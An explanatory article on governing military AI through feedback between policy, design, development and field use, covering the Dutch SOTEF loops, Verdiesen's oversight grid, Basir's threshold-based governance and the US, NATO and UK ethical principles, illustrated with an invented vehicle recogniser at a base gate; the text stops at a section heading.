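# Governing military AI through feedback between policy, design, procurement, testing and field use

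## Military AI, its life cycle and feedback loops

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use to plan, prepare or conduct operations. The term covers both weapons that select and attack targets and software that only advises a commander. Governing such a system means deciding what it may do, checking that it stays within those limits, and changing the system or the limits when it does not. A defence ministry can do most of this for a rifle before it enters service, because the rifle will be much the same ten years later. An AI model may go through several versions in its first year, so governing it depends on feedback. What soldiers learn from using the system has to reach the people who write its rules, specification, contract and tests, and those people need the power to act on it.

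Image recognition, which sorts the objects in camera or radar pictures, is one of the simpler forms of military AI. Target recommendation algorithms go further by listing people and buildings that might be targets, and humans then decide whether to strike. The law professor Mitt Regan describes Israel's use of AI in Gaza this way in the Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025). *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on a tool that uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that US Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team of such agents, including network analysts. Autonomous drones can select and attack a target after launch with no further human order.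 The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in autumn 2026, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the first deadlines for firming up the plan.

Target-recommendation software is a decision-support system, which gives a human information, rankings or recommendations but does not itself apply force. Office and logistics software falls outside the definition of military AI, even if many soldiers use it. GenAI.mil, the chatbot portal of the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025), reached 1.5 million users (Nichols, 2026, *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*). The classification depends on the task, so a chatbot that drafts leave forms is office software, but the same chatbot is military AI when used in a targeting cell.

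### Why approval does not last

The vehicle recogniser is an invented example that illustrates the difficulty. Cameras film the road past a military base, and image-recognition software marks each approaching vehicle as hostile or civilian. The mark appears on a guard's screen, and the guard decides how to respond under the base commander's rules. About 400 civilian vehicles pass on an ordinary day, and hostile ones are rare. If the software marks just one civilian vehicle in a hundred as hostile, the guard gets four false alarms a day.

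The setting resembles a scenario in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024), written mostly at the Dutch research organisation TNO. In that scenario, attackers disguise car bombs as civilian traffic and accelerate as they near the gate of an urban base. The commander has installed rapid-fire guns that can fire automatically inside a defined zone once a guard has given the order. The invented recogniser has no gun, but its marks can still lead a guard to use one.

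Suppose the army has tested the recogniser and approved it. The contractor then finds that it misses pick-up trucks and retrains the model. The new version catches the trucks, but it is not the model the army tested. Performance also changes as the training data become outdated, even if the software stays the same. This can happen when winter comes, or when a road closure sends farm lorries past the base that hardly appeared in the training pictures. Such a change in performance, caused by changes in the world, the data or the users since testing, is called drift.

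After the software has marked vehicles correctly for weeks, a guard may stop looking closely at them. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Heijnen and colleagues list over-reliance and neglect among the human changes that can undo a system's good behaviour, and Regan adds that operators may start to rely on a tool informally for jobs it was never intended to do. The enemy also watches which vehicles get through, and may hide the next bomb in a bread van if the software reliably passes them.

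Users and opponents adapt to rifles too, so AI differs from older weapons partly in degree. But an AI system itself changes along with everything around it, and its performance depends heavily on how closely present conditions resemble past data. Researchers therefore treat the whole arrangement as a socio-technical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that decide what it does. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht note that such accounts often neglect integrators, a group in addition to developers and users. For the recogniser, these would be the staff who connect the contractor's model to the base's cameras and the guard's screen.

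### Two meanings of "life cycle"

A military system's life cycle runs from the decision to seek it, through design, purchase, testing and use, to its withdrawal. In Resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the UN General Assembly referred to the "whole life cycle" of military AI and listed eleven stages, placing sale and procurement after use. *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, published by Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues in June 2026, shortly before UN consultations in Geneva, argued that people who agree on governing AI "across the life cycle" often mean two different things by the phrase.

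To engineers, a life cycle is an ordered set of stages. *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025) uses four: plan, design, develop and deploy. For the recogniser, planning settles what the software is for and what the guard's role will be. Design produces requirements, which are statements of what a system must do, precise enough to test and to put in a contract. Development covers building the system and testing it. The tests include the developers' own and operational testing, which is a trial with ordinary users in realistic conditions, here real guards on a real road. Deployment includes maintenance and configuration, which means setting the system's limits, data and tasks for a particular mission. At some point before use, a state conducts a legal review to check that it can lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Article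 36 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty on the law of war, requires this review of the states bound by it.

Assaad and Hepworth's scheme repeats three activities at every stage: checking the legal and policy requirements, preparing the humans, and assessing risk. It is meant to make someone accountable for each activity at each stage and to ensure that they record it. Assaad and Hepworth adapted the scheme from a longer framework of nine stages and five activities, and left out ethics, which they considered too broad and subjective to capture.

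Lawyers, ethicists and political scientists tend to use "life cycle" for a process without a fixed order. In this second sense, Dorsey and colleagues write, technologies, institutions, legal duties, professional habits and political incentives continually affect one another. In their account, responsibility emerges from the continuing relations between engineers, commanders, operators, procurement officials, legal advisers and the people whom the system affects. Assaad is an author of both texts, so the two senses do not belong to opposing camps. The later essay recognizes that the engineering life cycle provides governance throughout a system's life, and argues that questions of human control and moral responsibility should be considered alongside it from the planning stage on.

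The choice of meaning changes who has to answer for a failure. In a 1988 case that Regan retells, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's equipment correctly showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian signal. Crew members, who were fighting armed speedboats at the time, reported a descending aircraft with a military signal, and the captain fired. The official investigators blamed human error under stress. Later research examined how the software was developed. The display showed the aircraft's altitude but not its rate of change, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times and subtract them in their heads or by hand. A systems engineer had suggested showing the rate of change, but the design went ahead without it.

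Someone who looks only at the moment of use will hold the crew and the captain responsible. Viewing the life cycle as ordered stages adds whoever was accountable for the design. Viewing it in the socio-technical sense also means asking who could have learned, in the years between the design decision and the shooting, that crews would struggle with this display under fire, and whom they could have told. On that view, a navy that gave its sailors no way to report problems to the designers shares the responsibility, even if every stage had a named owner who signed the required form.

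The socio-technical sense also moves responsibility earlier. Dorsey and colleagues want planners to ask whether to use a system at all before asking how to use it responsibly, because goals and risk limits are fixed long before anyone writes code. They also worry that life-cycle talk can become another checklist. Their main remedy is to keep written records of intended uses, assumptions, test methods, known limits and human reviews. For example, a note that the recogniser's training pictures contained no snow would be very useful to a commander in winter. The essay argues from concepts and offers no worked case, so it gives reason to expect that such records would help but doesn't show how much.

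### The parts of a feedback loop

A feedback loop is an arrangement in which people or devices observe the results of an action and use them to change the next action. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, a book on safety engineering, gives four conditions for controlling any process. The controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it works. Leveson adds that control actions always lag. For a military institution it helps to sort this into five parts:

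- A standard. For the recogniser, this could be a limit on how often it may mark a civilian vehicle as hostile.
- An observation. The screen shows only the software's marks. Somebody has to find out, and write down, what the vehicles really were.
- A comparison of the observation with the standard. This takes a count of all the traffic as well as the mistakes, and some judgment about whether a bad week was chance. Here the controller's model of the process comes in.
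- Someone with the power to change things. The guard can disregard a mark and the commander can switch the software off, but it may be that only the contractor can retrain it.
- A delay. If a month passes between a fault and its correction, 12,000 civilian vehicles will have driven past in the meantime.

A feedback loop can break at any of these points. Leveson recounts that before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA had data from earlier launches on hot gas eroding the rubber seals of the booster rockets, and engineers had voiced concern about how the seals behaved in the cold. But the relevant NASA database never included the fact that the second seal provided no real backup, and the people who decided to launch did not know it. The captain of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise could have kept the ship at its mooring, but he left in the mistaken belief that the car-deck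 doors were shut.

A feedback loop can fall short of its standard even when all its parts are in place. Meadows's *Thinking in Systems*, an introduction to systems theory, uses the example of a thermostat set at 18°C in a house that leaks heat. The furnace and thermostat both work, but the room settles slightly below 18°C because heat keeps escaping while the correction is on its way. Drift and enemy adaptation have a similar effect on military AI. An army that corrects its recogniser every few months against an enemy who changes vehicles every few weeks will always be somewhat behind, and how far behind depends largely on the delay.

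The thermostat is a balancing loop, which reduces a departure from a standard. A reinforcing loop enlarges a change already under way, as interest does in a savings account. The recogniser could easily produce both. When a guard reports false alarms and the contractor corrects them, the loop is balancing. If the contractor instead retrains the model on marks that guards have accepted, the loop can become reinforcing. A tired guard accepts some wrong marks, the next version is trained on them as correct examples and makes more of the same mistakes, and guards who have learned to trust the screen accept those too. Nobody logs the problem, because the guards who should notice it have stopped checking the marks independently. Reinforcing loops can also do good. Guards who see that their reports lead to repairs will probably report more.

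### Meaningful human control

A feedback loop corrects a system towards some standard. For military AI, the standard that governments and campaigners invoke most often is meaningful human control, the demand that humans stay in control of what a system does and morally responsible for it. The term has no agreed official definition. Heijnen and colleagues report that two Dutch advisory councils found no international agreement beyond the idea that human judgment should always be preserved. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that such control requires more than a human presence. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is "in the loop" but controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

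Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if the facts had been different. For example, an image classifier that was very successful at sorting wolves from huskies turned out to be detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The recogniser could fail in the same way. If most training pictures of hostile vehicles came from dusty tracks, it might be marking dust, and an ordinary test on similar pictures would not reveal this. Probabilistic software can still satisfy the tracking condition, but someone has to set a threshold for sufficient reliability.

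Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to meet two conditions. They must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and they must understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon because nobody trained them properly. Although they all mean well, none of them meets both conditions. The result is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

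This fits awkwardly with Regan's suggestion that accountability can be distributed over many people at many points in the life cycle instead of resting on a single agent. The suggestion seems right as a description of how armed forces work. But if the contractor's engineer understands the technical side and the base commander the moral side, their combined understanding does not satisfy tracing. One of them has to learn what the other knows, and both have to keep learning as the software changes. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, add that, to be fair, a person's responsibility should match that person's ability and authority to control the system, so it would be wrong to blame the guard for a fault that only the contractor could see or fix.

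Critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined and short of concrete guidance for designers, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. The tracking condition in particular does not specify whose reasons count, such as the guard's, the commander's or the legislature's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition may disagree about whether a given system meets it. They also concede that control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is culpable for that reason.

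Either condition can fail after it has been met. A recogniser that tracked the right features in summer may not in winter, and a commander who understood it may hand over to one who does not. Heijnen and colleagues designed their socio-technical feedback (SOTEF) loop to keep re-establishing both conditions through nested loops for governance, design, development and operation.

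## Four nested loops: the SOTEF model and its alternatives

The SOTEF loop began with the more general problem of how to write goals for very capable AI systems so that people would still accept the results. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, discuss machines that follow orders literally. Such a machine, told to make everyone smile, might paralyse people's facial muscles. Aliman and Kester argue that part of the problem is the utility function, a formula that scores each possible outcome so that the machine can pick the action with the highest score. Classical utility functions score only the final state of the world. People making moral judgments also consider who did what to whom, and their judgments vary with their culture, experience and mood.

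*Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) proposes replacing the classical utility function U(s′), where s′ is the resulting state, with Uₓ(s, a, s′). This is the score that a person x gives to the whole passage from a starting state s through an action a to the result s′. For example, a car bomb at a defended gate may kill one bystander, or the base's gun may kill one while stopping the car. If s′ records only the number of dead, U(s′) is the same in both cases, but Uₓ(s, a, s′) can differ.

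When people write such a function explicitly on behalf of a society, Aliman and Kester call it an ethical goal function. They build it by adding up the preferences of all N members:

U(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wₙᵢ fₙᵢ(Cᵢ)

Each Cᵢ is a group of related quantities that scientists can measure, fₙᵢ is the curve person n uses to turn that group into a value, and wₙᵢ is the weight person n gives it. Each person's weights sum to one, so everyone has the same total weight to distribute. People may disagree about the weights, but they have to agree on which quantities may count, the method of adding up, and a measure for judging the function once the machine is in use, such as public satisfaction with it.

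The function goes out of date as moral judgments change, so Aliman and Kester want society to revise it at regular intervals, just as it holds elections regularly. They call this revision a socio-technological feedback loop. Before deployment, people would watch films or virtual-reality scenes of what the machine might do, and researchers would record how pleasant or unpleasant the viewers found them. A panel of representative experts could stand in for the whole population.

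Both papers are conceptual and deal with advanced AI in general. The formula has a problem when applied to a weapon, because it sums only over members of the society that writes it, which excludes civilians outside a gate in a foreign country.

### The 2023 procedure

TNO turned the idea into a way of governing a whole military system in a position paper for the first global summit on responsible military AI, which the Dutch government hosted in February 2023. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, keep the name "socio-technological feedback loop" but spread it over four nested loops, for governance, design, configuration and operation. The goal function becomes one optional part. They concentrate on systems with a high risk of unintentional harm, so the procedure is not meant for a commander who intends to break the law.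 It has seven steps:

1. Form a stakeholder team. Some formal body, probably the government, decides who belongs on it. The candidates include legal experts, legislators, ethicists, military users, engineers, AI developers and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and every member needs a mandate to decide.
2. Assess unintentional harm. The team takes one specific system in one specific context and looks for all the ways in which it could do harm that nobody intends.
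3. Define the mission's goals and the values that apply. Armed forces now usually write down only constraints, such as rules of engagement. Elands and colleagues want the values behind the constraints on paper too, and consider this the legislator's responsibility.
4. Decide whether to use a harm model, and of what type.
5. Verify and validate, for example by simulation. The team checks whether unintentional harm stays below an acceptable level over a large number of situations, and whether the system interprets its surroundings correctly.
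6. Judge whether humans have meaningful control. If they do, the team may declare the system fit for initial use on that mission. If not, it returns to its earlier choices.
7. Repeat the check periodically for as long as the system is in use.

A harm model is an approximate representation of the team's goals and values, and it can serve as an instruction to the system. For a fairly predictable machine in a bounded setting, a set of rules may be enough. Elands and colleagues give the example of Goalkeeper, the Dutch navy's close-in defence gun. More complex settings require careful design of how people and AI work together. In the most extreme case, when an attack involves too many incoming weapons for humans to respond to each one, Elands and colleagues would allow control "before the loop", in which people fix the values in advance as a mathematical model and the machine then acts without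 them. They present this as a trade-off, since the model may leave out something people care about, but refusing to use AI may also lead to deaths.

The example is a counter-drone system at a UN compound. Villagers are walking to the compound for shelter while dozens of small drones carrying grenades fly towards it. Shooting down a drone above the villagers could kill them, so the commander sends up a drone of her own and uses its pictures to choose safe targets. Then the pictures stop reaching her. She can keep shooting without knowing where the villagers are, cease fire, or switch the system to fully automatic. Ceasing fire would soon endanger the villagers too, since the first of them are about to arrive and have no immediate shelter. She switches to fully automatic. The system is less accurate than a skilled operator, but it still receives her drone's data, and its designers have programmed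 it not to attack drones above people.

The advance work helped the commander, because the designers had already settled that the machine must spare the people below. But Elands and colleagues add that the human operator must take over when a situation falls outside the machine's objectives and its model of the world. The commander gave up control because she could no longer see. If something unforeseen happened on the ground, she would have to take control back blind, and someone would first have to notice that the machine's model no longer fitted the situation.

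### Governance, design, development and operation

The 2024 chapter brings the two earlier stages together, since its authors include Kester, Elands and Heijnen. Heijnen and colleagues changed the name to socio-technical feedback loop and replaced the position paper's configuration loop with a development loop. The position paper had used "configuration" for two different jobs. Its diagram shows end users setting constraints in the configuration loop, but the caption treats configuration as another word for development, in which engineers build the system. In the 2024 version, engineers build the system in the development loop, and configuration becomes the first step of operation.

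People in each larger loop set the terms for the loops inside it and are supposed to learn from experience in those loops. The chapter orders the loops from slow to fast but gives no durations.

Legislators, policymakers and legal experts work in the governance loop, the slowest of the four. They set the laws, policies and principles that people in the inner loops must follow, such as international humanitarian law or NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI. In return, they should receive evidence on whether those rules are adequate. Heijnen and colleagues acknowledge that this seldom happens in an orderly way. Governance relies on committees and debates that are often one-time exercises, and experience with a particular system reaches them ad hoc, depending on events in society. Even if an army kept excellent incident records, legislators might not read them until there was a scandal.

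In the design loop, an interdisciplinary group decides what the system is for, which tasks fall to humans and which to the machine, and who is responsible for what. The group passes requirements, including ethical and legal ones, inward. It passes ideas for new uses, which may need new rules, outward. People from the governance side also take part and mark where developers must follow the specification strictly and where they have some freedom. The SOTEF paper acknowledges two difficulties, choosing the right stakeholders and turning values into concrete requirements. For instance, if a machine is to warn its operator of danger, somebody has to specify what safety means and how the machine could assess it.

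Engineers dominate the development loop, but it also covers training courses and the organisation that will support the system. The loop sends a tested combination of machine and trained people inward to the users, and sends reports outward when a requirement is technically impossible or conflicts with a limit that governance has set. Its weakness is that developers may make moral decisions by default. In the invented example of the vehicle recogniser at the base gate, an engineer must set the confidence threshold at which the software marks a vehicle as hostile. A lower threshold catches more bombs but puts more innocent drivers at risk. If the requirements don't cover this trade-off, the engineer decides it alone. The paper also describes reliable verification and validation as an open problem.

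The operation loop is the innermost, and commanders and operators run it. They decide whether to deploy the system, configure it for the mission, and use it. A decision not to deploy is also feedback, and should lead the designers to reconsider their work. Heijnen and colleagues say that people currently neglect the gap between development and use, and that methods for configuration are lacking. Moving configuration from its own loop into this one did not fix these problems.

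They also accept that direct human intervention is sometimes impossible, because communications fail or there is no time. They therefore define operational control broadly, to include reviews before, during and after a mission. This definition makes it easier to see where feedback could come from, but a review held after a mission cannot protect the people endangered during it.

### How quickly each control acts

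Heijnen and colleagues list fifteen methods and functions for the loops. For each, they give the loop it belongs to, the part of the system it acts on, the human who uses it, the feedback that shows whether it is working, and the response time, meaning the delay between an act of control and the behaviour it is meant to control.

| Response time | Number listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Under ten seconds | 2 | A remote operator takes over from a surveillance system in an unexpected situation; the level of automation changes with the operator's workload |
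| Ten seconds to one day | 2 | A soldier calls up a predefined plan for watching an area; a human and an AI system plan a mission together |
| More than one day | 11 | Legislators ban a system from urban areas; planners put a fence around it; engineers select training pictures; trainers prepare soldiers to work with it |

The four faster methods all belong to the operation loop. Every method listed under governance, design or development takes longer than a day. So if a fault appears in the middle of an attack, the people at the gate can use only what was put in place during earlier loops, such as an off switch or a way to take over.

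The categories are rough, since "more than one day" covers both a fence and an international treaty, and the authors note that response time is relative to the operation and its risk. Response time also excludes any delay before somebody acts. Suppose the guards need three weeks to notice that the recogniser mistakes farm lorries for hostile vehicles, and the contractor needs one more week to retrain it. Retraining has a response time of one week, but the fault lasts four weeks. An army that wants shorter delays may gain more from faster reporting than from faster engineering.

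### The gun at the gate

The paper follows one weapon through the loops: RivalReveal, the gate-defence gun from the car-bomb scenario. It can fire at several levels of autonomy. The main hazard is that the gun hits a bystander, and the base is so cramped that its own personnel cannot always stay out of the target zone. The guard may also mistake a civilian car for a car bomb, or the reverse.

Governance comes first, with a weapon review under existing regulations. Legislators could also restrict where armed forces may use such a gun. The chapter gives the example of a ban on using an AI system in urban environments, which would keep RivalReveal away from the urban base that needs it. Such a ban would have serious consequences, since bombers have been attacking this base for months, and designers should leave the decision to legislators.

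The results of the review then lead to design requirements for the guard's interface and for what the gun does automatically when something fails. Designers can also change the surroundings. The paper lists a fence among its methods, and one that kept a footpath out of the target zone might protect bystanders more than better software would.

During development, engineers build all this and assemble a set of pictures of representative hostile vehicles. Trainers teach guards and commanders to use and configure the gun, and an evaluation follows. Once the gun is in use, the organisation records incidents and practical experience and assesses them against public values. It can use what it learns to train operators, improve the design, or reconsider the ethical guidelines.

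An invented incident shows how this would work. A taxi with failed brakes speeds towards the gate, the guard orders the gun to fire, and the driver dies. Within hours, the commander could place concrete blocks on the approach road so that no car can gain speed by accident. The developers could check whether the training pictures misled the guard, though a runaway taxi may look exactly like a car bomb. The designers could add a warning light or a barrier that gives drivers a chance to react. The people in the governance loop could ask whether speed alone ever justifies opening fire.

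These responses are compatible, but somebody has to decide how many of the loops should review the incident. If the commander's concrete blocks work, there will be little pressure for a wider review, and another base may repeat the mistake. Heijnen and colleagues want people with an overview of the whole system to direct the reviews, but they do not say which office that would be.

They also call their scenario small and simplified, and say it leaves out changes in what the people and machines can do. RivalReveal therefore illustrates the first pass through the loops much better than the later passes, which they designed the method for.

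### Verdiesen's framework

Verdiesen, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, arranged oversight by time. Verdiesen's Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework is a grid with columns for the periods before, during and after a weapon's use. Its rows are a governance layer of institutions, a socio-technical layer of operators and commanders, and a technical layer for the weapon itself. Applied to the Dutch armed forces, the grid contains instruments that already exist:

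| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate | Targeting process | Post-mission review |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement | Forward air control | After-action report |
| Technical | Weapon control status | Guidance, for weapons that have it | Battle damage assessment |

A fully autonomous weapon leaves two gaps in the middle column. No independent institution monitors the weapon during use, and the human who launched it no longer controls its individual actions. Verdiesen proposes treating the weapon's software as a black box and checking its inputs and outputs. Before use, stakeholders turn values into norms, and norms into observable requirements. During use, monitors check whether the system meets them. Afterwards, a forum with the power to demand an account reviews the results, and its findings go into the requirements for the next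 deployment.

In Verdiesen's worked example, an autonomous aircraft protects soldiers who are clearing explosives from a road. It may attack only when it has identified its targets as enemy fighters with 99% confidence, and it attacks three people behind a rock. The review after the mission finds confidence levels of 97%, 100% and 100%. An outside audit committee then discovers that the system applied the limit to the group's average, which was 99%, instead of to each person. Engineers correct the requirement, and a weapons-review committee assesses the system again before it returns to use.

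That is more definite than the SOTEF chapter about which document records the fault and which committee acts on it. The drawback is that the loop closes only between deployments. This may be fine for an aircraft that flies separate missions, but a recogniser that watches a gate all year has no next deployment unless somebody declares one.

Schipper (2025), in *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, tested the framework against three policy documents and eleven interviews with Dutch military, legal and technical staff. The framework was good for locating gaps in oversight but poor at prescribing how to address them. Interviewees doubted that a confidence score means much, because a well-trained model can fail in unfamiliar surroundings while its confidence score stays high. If they are right, applying the 99% limit to each person would make the aircraft's rule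 stricter but not necessarily safer. They also pointed out that a weapon that destroys itself also destroys its records, and suggested sending a second drone to observe. Eleven interviews can show whether the grid matches what practitioners see, but not whether using it would reduce an army's mistakes.

The Dutch models share a weak point in the governance loop. Verdiesen found that the results of post-mission reviews often fail to reach the next mission mandate, probably because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while the Netherlands conducts the review. Feedback is more frequent at lower levels, where the military controls both ends of the loop. Heijnen and colleagues also describe feedback in the governance loop as irregular.

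### Governance as a control problem

Heijnen and colleagues ask for regular reviews but set no threshold that would force one. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025), by Basir, an engineer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, makes thresholds central. It divides governance into six layers, numbered here from the bottom up. In the first two, people translate values into measurable limits and then model the system's likely effects on users and institutions. The third consists of safeguards in the software, and the fourth of interfaces that track how far users rely on the system. The fifth is continuous auditing, and the sixth is a governance board that can order changes or suspend the system.

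Basir describes the whole arrangement in the language of control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

yₜ = h(xₜ) + vₜ

uₜ = π(y₀, …, yₜ; κ)

Here xₜ is the state of the system at time t, including the model version, the interface settings and the users' habits. The intervention uₜ might be a stricter threshold or a return to an older version. The disturbances wₜ include new data, changing institutions and hostile manipulation. Monitors observe the state only through the measurements yₜ, whose error vₜ covers noise, biased samples and late reports. The rule π selects an intervention based on the measurements so far, and κ stands for the thresholds, escalation rules and permitted actions that the governance board has set. In SOTEF, the governance loop passes κ inward.

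The board's thresholds define an admissible region, the set of states in which the system may operate. Basir uses four signals:

- Fairness drift, the distance between the model's present predictions for a group of people and its original ones, must stay below a limit.
- Autonomy preservation must stay above a limit. It is A = 1 − (automation-only decisions ÷ all decisions), where an automation-only decision is one that no human has meaningfully reviewed or could override or contest.
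- Cognitive burden, an estimate of the mental load on users, must stay below a limit.
- Explanation clarity, from tests of how well users understand the system, must stay above a limit.

When a signal crosses its limit, the rule is to find the smallest intervention that would bring the system back into the region, weighing each option by the delay or human work it adds. Software can pass an uncertain case to a human at once, while retraining or a policy change waits for the board's slower cycle. Response times in the SOTEF table also divide into fast and slow, but Basir builds this division into the equations.

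Suppose the guard at the base gate accepts the software's mark on 100 of the day's 400 civilian vehicles without looking at them. Autonomy preservation is then 1 − 100/400 = 0.75, which is below Basir's illustrative threshold of 0.80 and triggers an alert. A modest remedy might be a second guard at busy hours. But the log counts a click on "confirm" as a human review even if the guard didn't look, so the recorded value could be close to 1 at a gate where nobody checks anything.

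Other parts of the scheme would need work before an army could use it. Basir illustrates it with hospital triage, cooperating self-driving vehicles and public benefits, but reports no deployment. An army would have to replace, or at least supplement, fairness between demographic groups with measures such as the rate of false alarms about civilians. Dealing with an enemy would be harder. Basir counts hostile pressure among the disturbances, but an opponent can watch each intervention and choose the next disturbance to defeat it. Basir does not claim that the system will always stay inside the admissible region, and offers the equations as an illustration.

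Taken literally, two of the governance equations also leave something out. In the first, the board updates its constraints by adding new or revised ones to the existing set. A limit it meant to relax would stay in force alongside the looser one, so the formula needs a way to remove constraints. The second describes a rollback, in which engineers restore the previous model, interface settings and policies but cannot bring back the guards' earlier alertness or undo what the enemy has learned.

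Even so, the thresholds would fill a gap in SOTEF. A team that had completed the seven steps from 2023 could write down, for each harm it had identified, which measurement would reopen the case and who would have to act on it.

### What the model takes for granted

The SOTEF procedure may bring together an NGO that wants a weapon banned, the company that hopes to sell it and an officer who needs it soon. Heijnen and colleagues concede that their method relies on willingness to cooperate, openness and harmony, which are rarely achieved. Outside groups may fear that taking part will compromise their independence, and some lack the time or money. Heijnen and colleagues reply that the method itself will provide arguments and tools for engagement by referring to applicable standards, and that they intend to collect experience on whom to involve and how. The first part of that reply seems weak,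 because a standard will get a reluctant contractor to take part only if a law or contract makes it binding.

The position paper required every team member to have a mandate to decide but gave no rule for settling disagreements. The 2024 chapter makes responsibility depend on which methods the participants choose. This is more practical, since a legislator has little to add to the selection of training images, but it also lets a ministry choose methods that give outsiders hardly any say.

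A bigger problem, which Elands and colleagues acknowledge, is that no institution exists to judge whether a team adequately represents the stakeholders. If the government selects the members, the buyer of the weapon also chooses who examines it. The team decides the list of harms, the values and the acceptable level of harm, so a gap in its membership affects every later step. For example, the team may overlook farm lorries if none of its members has lived near the base. Heijnen and colleagues hope to learn how to involve "unaccustomed" groups, such as citizens in a mission area. They look to governance to name the relevant groups and to designers to pick the representatives, which leaves open who would check that the team is representative.

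Even a representative team may struggle to state its values. The authors write that people's sense of right and wrong is often implicit and emotional, and that it depends on the situation and their role in it. To draw out these values, they suggest scenarios, short case descriptions and virtual-reality simulations, much as Aliman and Kester did in 2019. These could well reveal concerns that a meeting would miss. But if moral judgment depends on context, a guard may accept one level of risk in a simulator in The Hague and quite another at the gate after a month of bombings. The team would still have to decide which level to write into the requirements.

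Heijnen and colleagues say that no single method guarantees ethical behaviour and assume that a combination will do better, but their chapter reports no field trial of that assumption. They write that they are applying the method to realistic use cases to refine and test it, and they expect research in the Dutch ELSA (ethical, legal and societal aspects) Labs to extend their list of methods. The defence lab, led by TNO, won its funding in 2022, according to TU Delft's *First round of ELSA Labs awarded* (2022), and Universiteit Leiden lists it as running from 2022 to 2027. It is developing a method for analysing, designing and evaluating military AI through representative case studies. 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities, has published an early draft of that method. The draft has three phases, research, development and deployment, and begins by identifying values such as safety,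 security and freedom. The lab does not expect the method to produce standard answers. Mondai's *ELSA-lab DEFENCE* instead describes regulatory authorities that would give tailored advice, which might one day include advice on who belongs in a stakeholder team.

Case studies of this kind can show whether a real team can complete the steps and how long that takes. Testing whether the loops make a system safer would require a longer comparison that follows the same system through several updates and counts its errors in units that use the method and units that do not.

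## Turning principles into requirements

In the SOTEF model, engineers build to requirements, but the people in the governance loop mostly issue principles, such as "military AI should be reliable". Engineers cannot build to that principle, and testers cannot fail a system against it, until someone specifies what the system must do, in which conditions, and how often it may go wrong.

### The US, NATO and UK principles

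The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The US Department of Defense's *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, a memorandum that reaffirmed them, and AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a research network's copy of the text, define them roughly as follows:

- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
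- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology well enough, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the system does what its designers intended, unintended consequences can be detected and avoided, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

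According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Congress's audit office, the department's Responsible AI approach still implements these principles, although a January 2026 strategy also calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military use. NATO has six principles, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936, has five.

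| US | NATO | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility |
| Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
| Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding |
| Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
| Governable | Governability | Partly under responsibility, which covers the means of human control |
| – | Lawfulness | A separate duty alongside the principles |
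| – | – | Human-centricity |

The British and US principles overlap heavily. For anyone writing requirements, the biggest difference is the British principle of human-centricity, which requires a team to identify everyone a system affects, expressly including the targets of military action, and to assess the effect on each group. The US principles have no equally explicit duty towards people outside the armed forces.

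JSP 936 also requires teams to define performance targets and demonstrate, with a level of confidence that matches the risk, that the system meets them (a "must"). It recommends, but does not require, that they state in each requirement how testers will check it (a "should").

None of the principles contains a number, and it is hard to see how any could. JSP 936 alone covers everything from target recognition to personnel software, and an error rate that is tolerable for one would make no sense for the other.

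### From "reliable" to one per cent

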